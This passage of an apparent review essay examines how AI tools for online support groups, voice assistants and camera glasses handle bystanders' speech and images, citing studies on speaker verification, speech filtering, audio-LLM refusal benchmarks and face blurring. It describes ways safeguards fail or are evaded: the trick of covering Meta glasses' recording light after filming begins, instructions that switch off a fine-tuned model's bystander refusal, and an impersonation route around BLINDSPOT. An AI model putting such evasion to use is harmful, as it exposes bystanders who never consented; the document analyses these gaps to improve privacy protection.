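Correcting the "Privacy Issue" flag helps more with false alarms than with missed visitors. Suppose a member tells a story in which her husband walks in on a phone call, and GPT-4 wrongly flags another adult in the room. The facilitator can set the flag to 0, which divides the odds by 1.90. With a 50% cut-off, this withdraws the recommendation to step in only if the probability was below about 66%. A probability of 80% would fall to 68%, and the robot would still recommend stepping in, for other reasons. If GPT-4 misses a visitor, the facilitator can add the flag by hand, but only after noticing the visitor, when the alert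 is no longer needed.

The paper gives three examples of the robot's advice, none about privacy. After introductions, the robot suggested starting a goal-setting activity. When a story about a disaster distracted the group, it suggested returning to a review of progress. When a participant talked about loneliness, it suggested encouraging the others to offer support.

All three are sensible, but they don't show what GPT-4 would recommend if a partner walked in. "Ask her who is in the room" sounds equally sensible but could put a woman in danger. It is also unclear whether the advice would be about the partner, because Zhao and colleagues include the concept scores in one description of what GPT-4 receives when it writes advice but leave them out of two others. Since the system already gives GPT-4 examples of expert interventions to follow, a programme could add some based on facilitators'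 own protocols, such as moving the member to the waiting room without mentioning a voice.

### Protecting the group by analysing the bystander

The robot can warn the group about the partner only by processing what he or somebody else says about his presence. If he reveals it himself, Whisper and GPT-4 have already processed his words before the robot can give a warning, and those words may stay in the running summary for the rest of the session. He didn't agree to any of this, and it benefits the other members rather than him.

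The training data may also include speech from people who never joined the study. "Privacy Issue" could get a weight only because GPT-4 found signs of other adults in the eight recordings. Zhao and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board and designed the system to comply with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, but they describe no procedure for other people in participants' homes.

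There is a good case for detecting the partner anyway, since the other members cannot see him. He would lose little privacy if the software noted that another adult was present and immediately deleted his words. A human co-facilitator who heard him would also use what they heard to protect the group.

A system that works from transcripts has to analyse what the woman's partner said to detect that someone else was speaking. A test for a second voice could work without analysing his words, and is one of the techniques for keeping bystanders out of recordings. Even a flag alone would reveal that another adult was in the woman's room at a certain time. Still, using his voice to detect him is much easier to justify than keeping what he said.

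*For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) describes a robot that detects bystanders while keeping very little data. The robot teaches Japanese, and at the start of a lesson it records a profile of the learner's face and posture. Before it criticises the learner, it checks the surroundings with a camera. If someone who does not match the profile appears in three consecutive frames, the robot turns its body and display away from that person and shows the criticism on the display instead of saying it aloud. This would work even if the bystander never spoke. The software processed the images on a local computer, and the researchers cleared the learner's profile after the lesson.

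Forty people took part, half with this version and half with a robot that always spoke its criticism aloud. A research assistant came in partway through and sat two metres away. The robot then gave every learner the same criticism, however well they had done: "I didn't know that Japanese pronunciation could be butchered like that." Participants rated the version that hid its criticism as more aware of privacy and more socially competent, but it did not clearly make them less embarrassed.

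The researchers kept no detection logs, which protected the people on camera but left no record of how reliably the robot spotted the bystander. The bystander also knew about the experiment, so the study could not show how people feel when a robot scans them without asking. The approach would not transfer easily to the bedroom, because the robot could turn its head to search the room, while the woman's laptop camera is fixed in one direction and her partner is standing outside its view.

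### How other AI tools for groups handle consent

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) treats joining a meeting as consent, following the custom for AI note-takers of announcing the software and letting people decide whether to take part. The paper describes a speech agent, also called Jarvis, that attends Zoom meetings, follows the discussion of a shared document and speaks up when people get a fact wrong and do not correct it themselves. The agent appears in the participant list under its own name, with a video tile that shows whether it is listening, thinking or speaking.

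This approach is reasonable for a meeting about a research paper, where someone who objects can speak up or leave. But someone who leaves a substance-use group gives up its support. The approach does not work at all for the partner, who never joined the meeting.

Jarvis can also raise a virtual hand and wait for someone to call on it before it speaks. Oh and colleagues describe this as a way for the group to consent to each intervention. Of 23 people who tried Jarvis in live meetings, 10 preferred this mode, 5 preferred Jarvis to speak directly and 8 said it depended. But this permission covers only speaking, because Jarvis has already transcribed the conversation by the time it raises its hand, and it would keep transcribing even if the group turned down every request.

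The system is also designed for one person per audio stream. When two consenting participants shared a microphone, the transcript labeled them as a single speaker, "P15/16". If the woman and her partner shared a microphone, Jarvis would have no separate label for him, and so no simple way to leave him out.

Oh and colleagues argue that processing an online meeting in the cloud adds no new exposure, because the audio already goes to the meeting platform's servers. That is true of the audio's route, but contextual integrity also depends on who receives the audio and on what terms. Zoom transmits the partner's remark to the group, who hear it once, whereas an AI tool keeps it as text.

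Visible AI monitoring may make focus group participants more cautious and less willing to disagree, according to *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (Wang and Dow, 2026). The paper compares three roles for AI: a tool that helps the moderator behind the scenes, a co-host that everyone can see, and a host that runs the session. In each role, the AI can use text, speech or a body such as an avatar. A host with a body may lead people to guard what they disclose. A tool that sends the moderator private text has the least effect on the conversation, though its suggestions still influence what the moderator asks about. Wang and Dow drew these expectations from earlier research and did not test them in focus groups.

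Only the facilitator sees Zhao and colleagues' robot, so members may speak more freely than they would with Jarvis on the screen. They may also forget it is there, and then their consent depends on a form they signed weeks earlier. A programme could tell members about the robot at the start of each session and keep it off the screen after that. But the partner, who comes in halfway through, would miss the announcement.

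In *Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups*, Dust, Soleymani and colleagues (2026) recorded 96 people in 18 video support-group sessions led by an animated robot. A member of the research team controlled the robot throughout, but in half of the sessions the researchers told participants that it ran by itself. Those participants discussed their anxieties without knowing that a person was choosing the robot's responses, and the researchers explained the deception only at the end of the study.

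Participants who believed the robot was autonomous coordinated their head movements more strongly with each other, and stronger coordination was associated with fewer negative feelings after the session. This is some evidence that people in a group behave differently depending on who or what they think is listening. It is somewhat at odds with the idea that AI makes people guarded, but people can coordinate their movements without confiding in each other, and there were no sessions without a robot for comparison.

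Groups that meet by typed chat avoid recording bystanders' voices. The Canadian software for cancer groups analyses only what members type, so nothing a member's partner says in the room reaches the system, though he can still read the chat over the member's shoulder. *Therapist Feedback and Implications on Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Co-Facilitator* (Leung, Ng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the same software, proposed extending it to video meetings, with speech transcription and analysis of facial expressions. If the developers do this, the system could pick up bystanders' voices too.

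The therapists in that study had mixed feelings about automatic warnings that a participant was in distress. One complaint was that "the distress warning makes you feel that you have missed something." One therapist worried that a warning could serve as evidence of negligence if something terrible later happened to the patient. A stored privacy alert could create the same worry for a facilitator who saw it and decided, perhaps rightly, not to react.

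The therapists generally preferred a simpler feature without AI, in which the chat asked participants every half hour to pick emojis that showed how they felt. A video group could use a similar prompt to let members tell the facilitator privately that someone has come in, without any software analysing that person's speech. The prompt would not help if the partner could see the woman's screen, or if she was happy to have him there but the other members were not.

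## Keeping bystanders' voices out of AI systems

The robot co-facilitator depends on transcribed speech to detect a visitor, but most research on bystanders' speech is about how to keep it out of the record. Software can exclude this speech before recording, before transcription, or only when a model answers questions about the recording. Excluding it earlier leaves fewer copies of a bystander's words for someone to find.

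### Recording only the owner

In speaker verification, a device's owner first records a sample, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. The network does the same with each new stretch of speech, and a program accepts the speech as the owner's if the two lists are similar enough. The designer chooses the threshold for similarity. A stricter threshold keeps out more of other people's speech but also rejects more of the owner's.

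*Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in CONCORD, a design for always-listening assistants that record only their owners. The check runs on the owner's phone, so it would also limit the damage from a false activation. But it leaves the assistant with only half of the conversation. If Alice suggests a restaurant and Bob answers "Okay", Bob's assistant records that he agreed, but not what he agreed to.

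CONCORD tries to recover the missing facts in three steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, works out what it can from Bob's own words, his location and his calendar.
2. It checks what is still missing against a list of required details. For a medicine, these are the name, the dose and how often to take it.
3. Bob's assistant asks Alice's assistant for those details. Alice's assistant considers how sensitive they are and how close the two people seem from the way they talk. It then shares the details, asks Alice for permission or refuses.

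Srivastava and colleagues tested these steps on synthetic conversations between two people. CONCORD found 91.4% of the missing details, compared with 46.2% for a language model without its rules. It judged the relationship correctly in 96% of cases. It withheld information in 97% of the cases where it should have, and shared it in 86% of the cases where sharing was appropriate. Real conversations are probably harder, because a language model wrote the test dialogues to contain such gaps.

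In the bedroom, CONCORD would drop the partner's remark about the beer and then ask his assistant for anything important that was missing, which works only if he has an always-listening assistant too. His assistant could also ask hers questions. CONCORD's rules allow even highly sensitive information to be shared directly between people in an intimate relationship, and they count words such as "babe" and mentions of "the bedroom" as signs of intimacy. Unless the woman had set stricter permissions, her assistant might tell a controlling partner's assistant what she had said in her support group.

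### How much speech gets past the check

Srivastava and colleagues set the threshold to keep bystanders out, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, where a false positive is a stretch of someone else's speech that the program accepts as the owner's. They measured a rate of 0.8% on the soundtracks of 232 YouTube videos with several speakers.

The program checks two-second windows that overlap by half a second, so a new window starts every 1.5 seconds. An hour of bystander speech contains 3,600 / 1.5 = 2,400 windows, and 0.8% of those is about 19. The assistant would therefore keep up to 38 seconds of the bystander's speech. At the pace of television dialogue, that is roughly 80 words, enough to include a name, an address and a diagnosis.

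The partner's remark lasts about four seconds and overlaps three or four windows. If each had a 0.8% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be around 3%. The real risk may be higher, because some windows would contain the end of her sentence and the start of his. Srivastava and colleagues do not report how often these mixed windows get through.

The paper is less clear about how much of the owner's speech the program loses. It gives a true positive rate of 99.2% and a false negative rate of about 12%. These are the shares of the owner's speech that the program accepts and rejects, so at any one threshold they must add up to 100%. The false positive rate is 0.8%, so the 99.2% is probably the share of bystander speech that the program correctly rejected, mislabeled as the true positive rate.

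If the 12% is right, the assistant loses about one in eight windows of its owner's speech. That may be acceptable for a reminder app, but it would be a serious flaw in a transcript of a support group. The program might also lose the most important moments, since an owner who is crying or whispering sounds less like her recorded voice sample.

A tool for group conversations would need a voice sample from every member, so it would hold a voice profile of everyone in a substance-use group. It would also work best if it checked each member's audio separately, before the voices mixed. Srivastava and colleagues leave group conversations to future work.

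Camera glasses can use position as well as voice to pick out the wearer's speech, because the wearer's mouth is always at about the same distance from the microphones. *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (2025) describes a test with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on a dummy head, surrounded by loudspeakers that played bystanders' speech from 72 positions. Position helps less with a laptop, because a bystander may be as close to it as the user.

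### Sensors that do not need words

Unlike transcription tools, many sensors don't need to record what people say. Microphones in a care home, for example, can follow residents' routines from the sounds of cooking or washing. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (Nicolaou and Efstratiou, 2026) describes a 12-month project in three care homes where residents and carers were reluctant to consent because the system might record their conversations. The system stopped recording whenever it detected speech, but this meant a radio in the background could interrupt the monitoring for long periods.

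They therefore built a filter that suppresses speech and lets other sounds through, even when the two overlap. It treats everyone's speech alike, so visitors do not need to enrol. In a test with speech somewhat louder than the background, the speech-recognition model Whisper recovered 89.0% of the words before filtering and 5.2% after. About 2.2% would have matched by chance. Software also recognised household activities much better after filtering, because speech no longer drowned out the other sounds.

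The filter reduced the speech in recordings from real homes but did not remove all of it. A speech detector estimated that speech made up 8.5% of the audio before filtering and 2.7% after. Nicolaou and Efstratiou also assumed that an attacker would use ordinary speech-recognition software. An attacker who trained a model on filtered recordings could probably recover more of the speech.

Software can still infer a speaker's age, gender and ethnicity from recordings with the speech masked, as Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues (2025) show in *FeatureSense*. Their system passes on a limited set of measurements, such as loudness, instead of the sound. They report 60.6% less leakage of these traits than with earlier techniques. Like speech masking, FeatureSense is only for tasks that do not involve speech, such as detecting coughs or sirens. A cough detector in the bedroom could use either method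 and would not need to record the partner's remark.

### Separating voices before transcription

If a tool has already recorded both people, it can try to separate their voices before transcribing. Speech separation splits a recording into a track for each voice. A related technique, target speaker extraction, uses a sample of one person's voice to pull out that person's speech. The tool could extract the woman's voice, transcribe it and delete the rest.

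*Target speaker anonymization in multi-speaker recordings* (Tomashenko, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2025) tested extracting one speaker's voice from a recording for call centres, which may want to disguise a customer's voice but leave the operator's unchanged. The test used 2,500 mixtures of two people reading aloud. Speech recognition got 2.7% of the words wrong in the original recordings of single speakers, 14.4% after the better of two programs had extracted one speaker from the mixtures, and 23.9% after the extracted voice was disguised.

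Most of the added errors after the disguise were extra words, which the software transcribed from fragments of the other speaker left in the extracted track. The error rate was highest, at 31.4%, when the two voices overlapped least, probably because the other person was then often speaking alone and the program let some of that speech through. The partner also speaks while the woman is silent, so part of his remark could end up in a transcript meant to contain only her words, with nothing to mark it as his.

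### Disguising a voice

Voice anonymisation keeps the words but replaces the sound of the voice. Researchers usually measure how well it hides the speaker by the equal error rate of an attacker's speaker verification program. This is the error rate at the threshold where the program wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. At 50%, the program does no better than guessing. In the call-centre test, Tomashenko and colleagues raised the rate from 3.0% for the original voices to about 37% for disguised voices in a mixture.

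The average risk of re-identification can hide large differences between people. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) tried to re-identify 4,949 people from their disguised voices in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*. Their programs compared each disguised voice with recordings of 21 to 22,024 known speakers, including the right one. With one utterance from each person, the programs failed to identify most speakers in nearly every attempt, but with five, they identified most speakers in every attempt.

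The researchers deliberately made this a hard test by training the attacking programs on speech from the same disguise system. Only five people were easy to identify in all 18 combinations of disguise, attacker and amount of speech, so it would be difficult to warn those most at risk in advance. A single remark from the partner might be safe, but the disguise would protect him much less if he came in every week and the tool kept all his remarks.

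People can also be identified by how they phrase things. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, disguised voices in recorded telephone conversations and then tried to identify the speakers from transcripts alone. The attack became more accurate as they added utterances, but paraphrasing the transcripts with a language model reduced its accuracy to roughly chance. Rewriting several utterances together worked better than rewriting them one at a time. A small model that could run on a local computer performed nearly as well as GPT-5, and using one avoids disclosing the transcript to an outside company.

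*Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) describes anonymising multiple speakers as crucial for therapy recordings. Anonymisation makes sense when a clinic shares recordings with researchers who have never met the patients. But if a recording picks up a woman's partner mentioning the beer in her fridge, anonymisation does little to hide him from people who know her. A paraphrase such as "we still have some beer from the weekend" reveals just as much about her fridge, so he needs the tool to delete the remark.

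### Teaching a model to refuse

Audio language models can answer questions about a recording without a separate transcript. To protect bystanders at this stage, the model has to answer questions about the main speaker and refuse those about anyone else. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability selective hearing and tests it with a benchmark, SH-Bench.

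The test set has 200 recordings. For half of them, the researchers recruited 100 people in pairs to read scripts set in places such as a coffee shop, a gym or a shared living area. One person spoke at length to an imaginary assistant, while the other now and then said something unrelated and often private. For the other half, the researchers took speech from a collection of recorded meetings and mixed a quieter second voice into a main speaker's track.

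Each recording comes with ten multiple-choice questions, five about each speaker. Each question has one correct answer, three wrong ones and a version of "I don't know". The model answers every question in two modes. In general mode, it should choose the correct answer to questions about either speaker. In selective mode, the researchers describe the main speaker and tell the model to ignore everyone else. The right answer to any question about the bystander is then "I don't know".

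This gives four accuracy scores, which Zhan and colleagues combine into one figure called Selective Efficacy. It is a harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.3% and 97.0% on the main speaker in the two modes, and 65.5% and 59.2% on the bystander:

4 / (1/97.3 + 1/97.0 + 1/65.5 + 1/59.2) = 75.8

The ordinary average would be 79.8. The table shows how other systems did, with all figures in percent.

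| System | Main speaker, general | Main speaker, selective | Bystander, general | Bystander, selective | Selective Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 97.0 | 65.5 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o audio | 72.3 | 84.4 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 56.1 |
| Llama-Omni 2 | 95.7 | 32.9 | 15.3 | 87.0 | 34.0 |
| Separation, Whisper and GPT-4o | 96.7 | 97.2 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B | 96.0 | 95.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 63.9 |
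| The same, after fine-tuning | 93.3 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 94.2 | 93.7 | 54.7 | 31.5 | 56.1 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 97.4 | 94.3 | 81.0 | 96.1 | 91.7 |

Llama-Omni 2 apparently answered "I don't know" to almost everything. This made it seem to protect bystanders well, but its answers about the main speaker were mostly wrong in selective mode. The fourth system separated the voices before transcribing them, but GPT-4o still answered half of the questions about bystanders correctly in general mode, so much of their speech had evidently survived the separation.

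### What fine-tuning adds

Zhan and colleagues improved two of the models with "bystander privacy fine-tuning". They made another 3,768 recordings from the meeting collection and paired each question with two instructions, one to answer normally and one to refuse if the question was about the bystander. After this training, Step-Audio-2-mini gave the right response to 96.1% of bystander questions in selective mode, up from 31.5%. When given no answer options, it refused 96% of such questions, up from 48%.

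The paper's abstract gives a 47-percentage-point improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro in selective mode, but the main results show a gap of 36.9 points (96.1% versus 59.2%). The larger figure may come from a separate test without the description of the main speaker, where the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 92.5% and Gemini 45.6%, a gap of 46.9 points. The abstract's other comparison, a 16-point gain in Selective Efficacy, matches the main results.

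Training on artificial mixtures made from meetings also helped with real recordings made in ordinary surroundings, though less. The fine-tuned Step-Audio-2-mini protected the bystander in 99.4% of cases on the mixtures and 92.8% on the real recordings. The recordings all have a single main speaker, and Zhan and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned models may fail when there is more than one. A support group has several main speakers, so the tool would have to treat each member's audio as a separate recording.

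A model also gets a higher Selective Efficacy score for understanding bystanders when nobody has told it to ignore them. Suppose a filter removed every trace of the bystander, and the model guessed among the four other options in general mode. If it scored 97% on the main speaker in both modes, and on the bystander scored 25% in general mode and 100% in selective mode, its Selective Efficacy would be about 57. That is well below Gemini's 75.8, even though the filter protects the bystander completely. The measure is useful for comparing models that have already received everyone's speech, but it is the wrong one for choosing between refusal and a filter.

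### Whether newer models do better

SH-Bench covers models from 2024 and 2025. Zhang, Hu and Sun's *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (September 2026) tests newer ones, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. It measures whether a voice assistant obeys a bystander, a different task that also requires the model to tell two people apart.

In 400 of the test's cases, a wearer talks to the assistant, and then either the wearer or a bystander farther away gives a command, such as to send a message. The assistant should obey if the wearer gives the command and stay silent if the bystander does. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent for only 7% of the bystander's commands. The best model without special training stayed silent for 14%, but it often chose the wrong action when the wearer gave the command.

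Training raised the figure to 91.3% for a version of Qwen3-Omni, which still obeyed all of the wearer's commands. However, much of the improvement depended on the bystander sounding farther away than the wearer. When both sounded equally close, the trained model stayed silent for only 35% to 50% of the bystander's commands. More varied training examples raised this to between 66% and 83%. Such a model would have difficulty distinguishing its user from a partner leaning over the laptop.

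These results give little reason to expect that newer general-purpose models will protect bystanders unless they are specifically trained to. However, the results do not show how a newer model would score on SH-Bench, where the instructions describe the main speaker and tell the model to ignore everyone else.

### Why refusal is the weakest safeguard

A model can refuse to reveal the partner's remark about the beer only after a device has recorded it. By then the remark may also be in a stored file, a transcript or a batch of recordings for human reviewers, and the model's refusal doesn't protect those copies. A facilitator who opens the transcript can read the remark without asking the model.

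A model that refuses to answer questions about a bystander may still have the information. When Zhan and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option, the fine-tuned Qwen model answered 55.4% of bystander questions correctly, even though they had told it to ignore the bystander. Guessing would give 25%. The fine-tuned Step-Audio-2-mini scored 28% under the same conditions, so it revealed almost nothing.

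Both models still answer questions about bystanders when instructed to use general mode. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy on these questions to more than 80%, from 54.7% for Step-Audio-2-mini and 48.2% for Qwen. The training made them better at understanding background speech as well as at refusing to discuss it. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore turn off the protection and get more accurate answers about bystanders than the models gave before fine-tuning.

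The model's answer may also need to depend on who is asking. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) uses the term "interactional privacy" for preventing a shared assistant from passing one person's information to another. A model that refuses to tell the woman what her partner said might still tell him what she said if he asks on the same laptop an hour later.

Refusal is still useful as a backup, because extraction and verification both let some speech through. It could also help with recordings a company already holds. But a tool that relies on refusal alone keeps everything the partner said and depends on the model to withhold it every time.

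### Filtering out the bystander also removes the warning

The partner's remark is a privacy problem for him, but it is also the only sign to the group that he is there. A filter that deletes it protects him, but the other members then keep talking without knowing that a stranger can hear them. The robot co-facilitator's transcript wouldn't show that he was there either.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can treat a bystander's voice as a reason for caution. Each model received 400 spoken requests on sensitive subjects, such as a stigmatised diagnosis, with other people talking in the background. The model was supposed to warn the user or hold back. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 94.3% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 72.8% and GPT-4o's audio model in 8.3%. The researchers had reminded the models that background sounds might matter, so the rates could be lower in ordinary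 use. If a filter had removed the background voices first, even Gemini 3 Pro could not have responded to them.

How much the group loses depends on where the filter sits.

| Where software removes the partner's voice | Is his remark in the transcript? | Can the AI tool warn the facilitator? | Can the facilitator hear him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the woman's laptop, before the call | No | No | No |
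| In the tool, before transcription | No | No | Yes |
| Only in the model's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On her laptop, which sends an alert | No | Yes | No |

The table assumes that each method works perfectly and that he speaks while her microphone is on. Filtering his voice out of the call itself is the worst choice for the group, because it also keeps the facilitator from hearing him, while he can still hear everyone through the laptop's speaker.

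The last design protects both sides best. Speaker verification already provides the signal it needs, because a voice that does not match the woman's sample is probably someone else's. Her laptop could immediately delete that audio and silently alert the facilitator that another voice is present.

The difficulty is false alarms. Five minutes of the woman's speech would contain 200 windows, so if the check rejected 12% of them, it would produce about 24 false alarms. Waiting for two rejected windows in a row would cut this to about three, if the errors were independent. Waiting for three in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the laptop might then miss her partner, because his four-second remark completely fills two windows at most.

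It would be better to use two thresholds. The laptop could delete any speech that it couldn't confidently match to her voice, but alert the facilitator only when a voice was clearly not hers. A television or a child could still set off the alert, so the facilitator would have to treat it as a reason to check, not as proof that her partner had come in.

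## Recording lights, opt-out signals and blurring for cameras

A camera could show whether the second voice in the bedroom was the woman's partner or a television, but it would have to film him. Designers have tried to protect people from cameras by telling them when one is on, letting them refuse, and removing them from the picture. Much of the effort this takes falls on the bystander.

### What a recording light asks of the person filmed

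Meta's glasses show a small light while they record. The light protects a woman in a shopping centre only if she faces the glasses, notices the light, knows that it means recording, and then walks away or asks the wearer to stop. The manufacturer only has to fit a working light, and the wearer doesn't have to do anything.

A bystander can easily miss a recording light. A German privacy agency found the indicators on Meta's glasses "not easily visible", particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight, according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*. A light is also less informative the more often a device records. On glasses that take a photo every few seconds, like Meta's "super-sensing" prototype, the light would have to stay on or keep flashing all day, and people would probably stop paying attention to it.

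Wearers can also hide the light. Meta's glasses are supposed to detect this and refuse to film, but by June 2026 modders had found a way around the light (Bradley, 2026, *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have A Huge Privacy Problem, Thanks To Modders*). In July, Meta said it would disable the camera if someone tampered with the light (Moon, 2026, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*).

In August, wearers could still use a much simpler trick and cover the recording light after they started filming. This worked because the glasses checked for a covered light only when a recording began (Schenck, 2026, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*). Meta released a fix, which Bell (2026) counted in *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record* as its second privacy update in less than two months. TechRadar reports that the fix worked in testing. It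 should stop casual wearers from taping over the light, but someone determined to film in secret can buy a different camera.

The light beside a laptop's webcam helps the woman's partner even less. It faces her and shows that the camera is on, not that a tool is transcribing the sound. A spoken announcement could reach him, unless she is wearing headphones to keep him from hearing the group.

### What wearers and bystanders want from camera glasses

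*Mind the Gap* reports a survey in China that measured how far the wishes of wearers and bystanders differ. Of the 232 people who answered as wearers, only 23% had ever owned or used camera glasses, and the rest were potential users. Another 293 people answered as bystanders. Each participant imagined six scenes: a street with travel companions, a shopping mall, a work meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym. They gave most answers on a seven-point scale.

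On average, wearers considered recording reasonable in all six scenes, although the gym scored 4.2, barely above the midpoint. Bystanders were more concerned about privacy than wearers were (5.1 versus 4.6 overall). The gap was widest at the private party, where a wearer might assume that friends don't mind.

The survey also asked about five kinds of information that a wearer could give and five protective measures. Across the six scenes, bystanders and wearers differed significantly on only two of these ten items. Bystanders wanted more information about where a recording would be shared than wearers were willing to give, and they were keener than wearers on consent being requested beforehand. Both gaps were widest in the gym, at 1.0 points for sharing information and 0.8 for consent.

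Some of this disagreement may come from how the researchers recruited participants. They found wearers through enthusiast groups and brand communities, and bystanders through university mailing lists. Frik and colleagues assigned the roles at random and found no significant difference between owners and bystanders in their main analysis. People who like gadgets may worry less about cameras, whether they are recording or being recorded. But they are also the most likely to buy the glasses, so bystanders may still be recorded by people who worry less than they do. Wearers who knew the glasses better were also less concerned, while bystanders' concern stayed high regardless of familiarity.

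Only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers considered recording lights sufficient, although everyone had just seen photographs showing where the light was and what it meant. They complained that the light is small, hard to see in bright surroundings, meaningless to people who don't know the product, and easy to cover. Most people in both groups wanted a sound as well. More bystanders than wearers wanted automatic phone notifications (41% compared with 25%), while more wearers than bystanders preferred that the wearer tell people (60% compared with 35%). A spoken warning requires no new technology, but the wearer has to remember to give it.

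In every scene, most bystanders said they would do something about being recorded. The most common response was to avoid the camera (52% to 80%), while fewer would ask the wearer to stop (26% to 51%). This suggests that a light mostly prompts bystanders to avoid the camera. However, these answers describe what people expect to do, and more of them might keep quiet in a real encounter.

In a follow-up, the researchers brought together ten pairs, each made up of a specialist in human-computer interaction and a camera-glasses user. The participants rated twelve safeguards, including the four below, on the same seven-point scale.

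| Safeguard | Who does the work | Protection, rated by specialists | Protection, rated by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ring of lights around the lens | The bystander, who has to notice and react | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| An app that asks bystanders for permission | Both sides, for every recording | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Automatic face blurring | The glasses | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Automatic switch-off in sensitive places | The glasses, once someone has mapped the places | 6.8 | 6.0 |

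Each group had only ten people, so small differences between these scores mean little, and the comments are more useful. One user asked about awareness, "I know, but can I stop it?" Another objected that if he met a hundred people at a tourist site, he would have to negotiate with all of them and would miss the moment he wanted to film. Users gave the permission app only 2.6 for convenience.

Automatic switch-off scored highest because bystanders don't have to do anything, and 60% to 70% of participants chose it for places such as gyms and changing rooms. But it is hard to build, because satellite positioning can't distinguish between floors of a building, and a private bedroom would not be on any map of places where recording is forbidden.

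### How a bystander can refuse with BLINDSPOT

In *BLINDSPOT*, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) describe a system that lets a bystander tell someone else's camera to blur their face. They built it on an ordinary Android phone, and it needs no face database or internet service.

1. The phone finds every face in the picture, draws a box around each one and follows it from frame to frame.
2. The bystander asks for blurring with a hand gesture, a blinking light or a radio tag.
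3. The phone uses the position of the signal to decide which face it belongs to.
4. It estimates the distance to the face and to the source of the signal, and ignores the request if they differ by more than 10%.
5. It blurs that face in the frames that follow, before it saves the video or sends it anywhere.

Bystanders turn on the blur by swiping a hand across their face from their left to their right, and remove it by swiping back. The phone tracks the hand over the last 0.3 seconds and ignores the movement unless the hand stays roughly level with the face, so that waving to a friend isn't mistaken for the gesture.

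For the light signal, the bystander wears a small LED on the chest that blinks an 18-bit code. At one bit per frame and 30 frames a second, this takes 0.6 seconds. The code includes a checksum, a few extra bits that let the phone recognise a garbled message.

The tag sends its request over Bluetooth. The phone then locates the tag with ultra-wideband, a radio technology that measures distance and direction from very short pulses. The phone takes a burst of readings, averages the last few, works out where the tag should appear in the picture and looks for a face there. It skips these steps for later requests from the same tag as long as it keeps the face in view.

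| | Hand gesture | LED | Ultra-wideband tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bystander needs | Nothing | A cheap light | An expensive tag |
| Range | 3 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Success, one person standing in normal indoor light | 90–100% | 85–100% | 85–100% |
| Success, six people moving about | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Typical delay for one person | 0.2 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 2 seconds |

The researchers tried each condition 20 times per person, so a single attempt changes one person's success rate by five percentage points. Only the gesture triggered false alarms, at a rate of up to 9% when six people were moving. A false alarm can remove a blur as well as add one. The LED did worst in bright light, where success at ten metres fell to 65%. That test used 1,000 lux, which the paper describes as a sunny day outdoors. Full daylight is usually at least ten times brighter, so the LED may do even worse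 in a park.

The delays matter because the camera keeps filming while the bystander signals. Two seconds of video contain 60 frames, all showing the face clearly. The phone also stops tracking a face after failing to detect it for one second, so someone who turns away for longer would probably have to signal again.

The distance check in step 4 is meant to stop impersonation. Suppose a bystander five metres from the camera has asked for blurring, and an attacker one metre from the camera swipes to cancel the request. The phone estimates how far away the attacker's hand and the bystander's face are from their sizes on screen, and rejects the swipe because the distances don't match.

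This works less well if the attacker is close to the bystander. At five metres, 10% is half a metre, so an attacker with a hidden tag right behind the bystander could probably pass the check. The check might also reject honest requests from small children, whose faces look farther away than they are. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou report no trials of attempted impersonation, and they leave faked or replayed radio signals to future work.

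Four of the five people who tried all three methods liked the tag best, mainly because nobody can see them using it. But bystanders still have to notice the camera and request blurring, and those who want the longer range have to buy and carry a device. One participant in *Mind the Gap* described gesture signals as "transferring the burden to the victim", and none of the users chose them for public places.

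Refusal also works only if the device's owner runs the software and makers agree on a common signal, which does not exist yet. The men who secretly filmed women for social media would have had no reason to install the software. It would not help the partner in the bedroom either, because he is out of the camera's view and the system does nothing about his voice.

It might be better to blur everyone from the start and let people signal when they want to be seen. BLINDSPOT already has a command for that signal. The people who needed to use it would mostly be the wearer's friends, who know about the camera and may want to be in the video. Blurring everyone would use more battery, though, and one glasses user said her pair could record only four ten-minute videos before the battery died, even without blurring.

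### How software picks out bystanders, and what blurring leaves

Other systems try to identify bystanders automatically, so that nobody has to signal. Software that works on finished photos can use only what is in the picture. Someone large, central and facing the camera is probably the subject, while someone small, near the edge and looking elsewhere is probably a bystander. These judgments can easily be wrong, as a user in *Mind the Gap* pointed out: he might be filming one person at the side of the frame while another stood in the middle.

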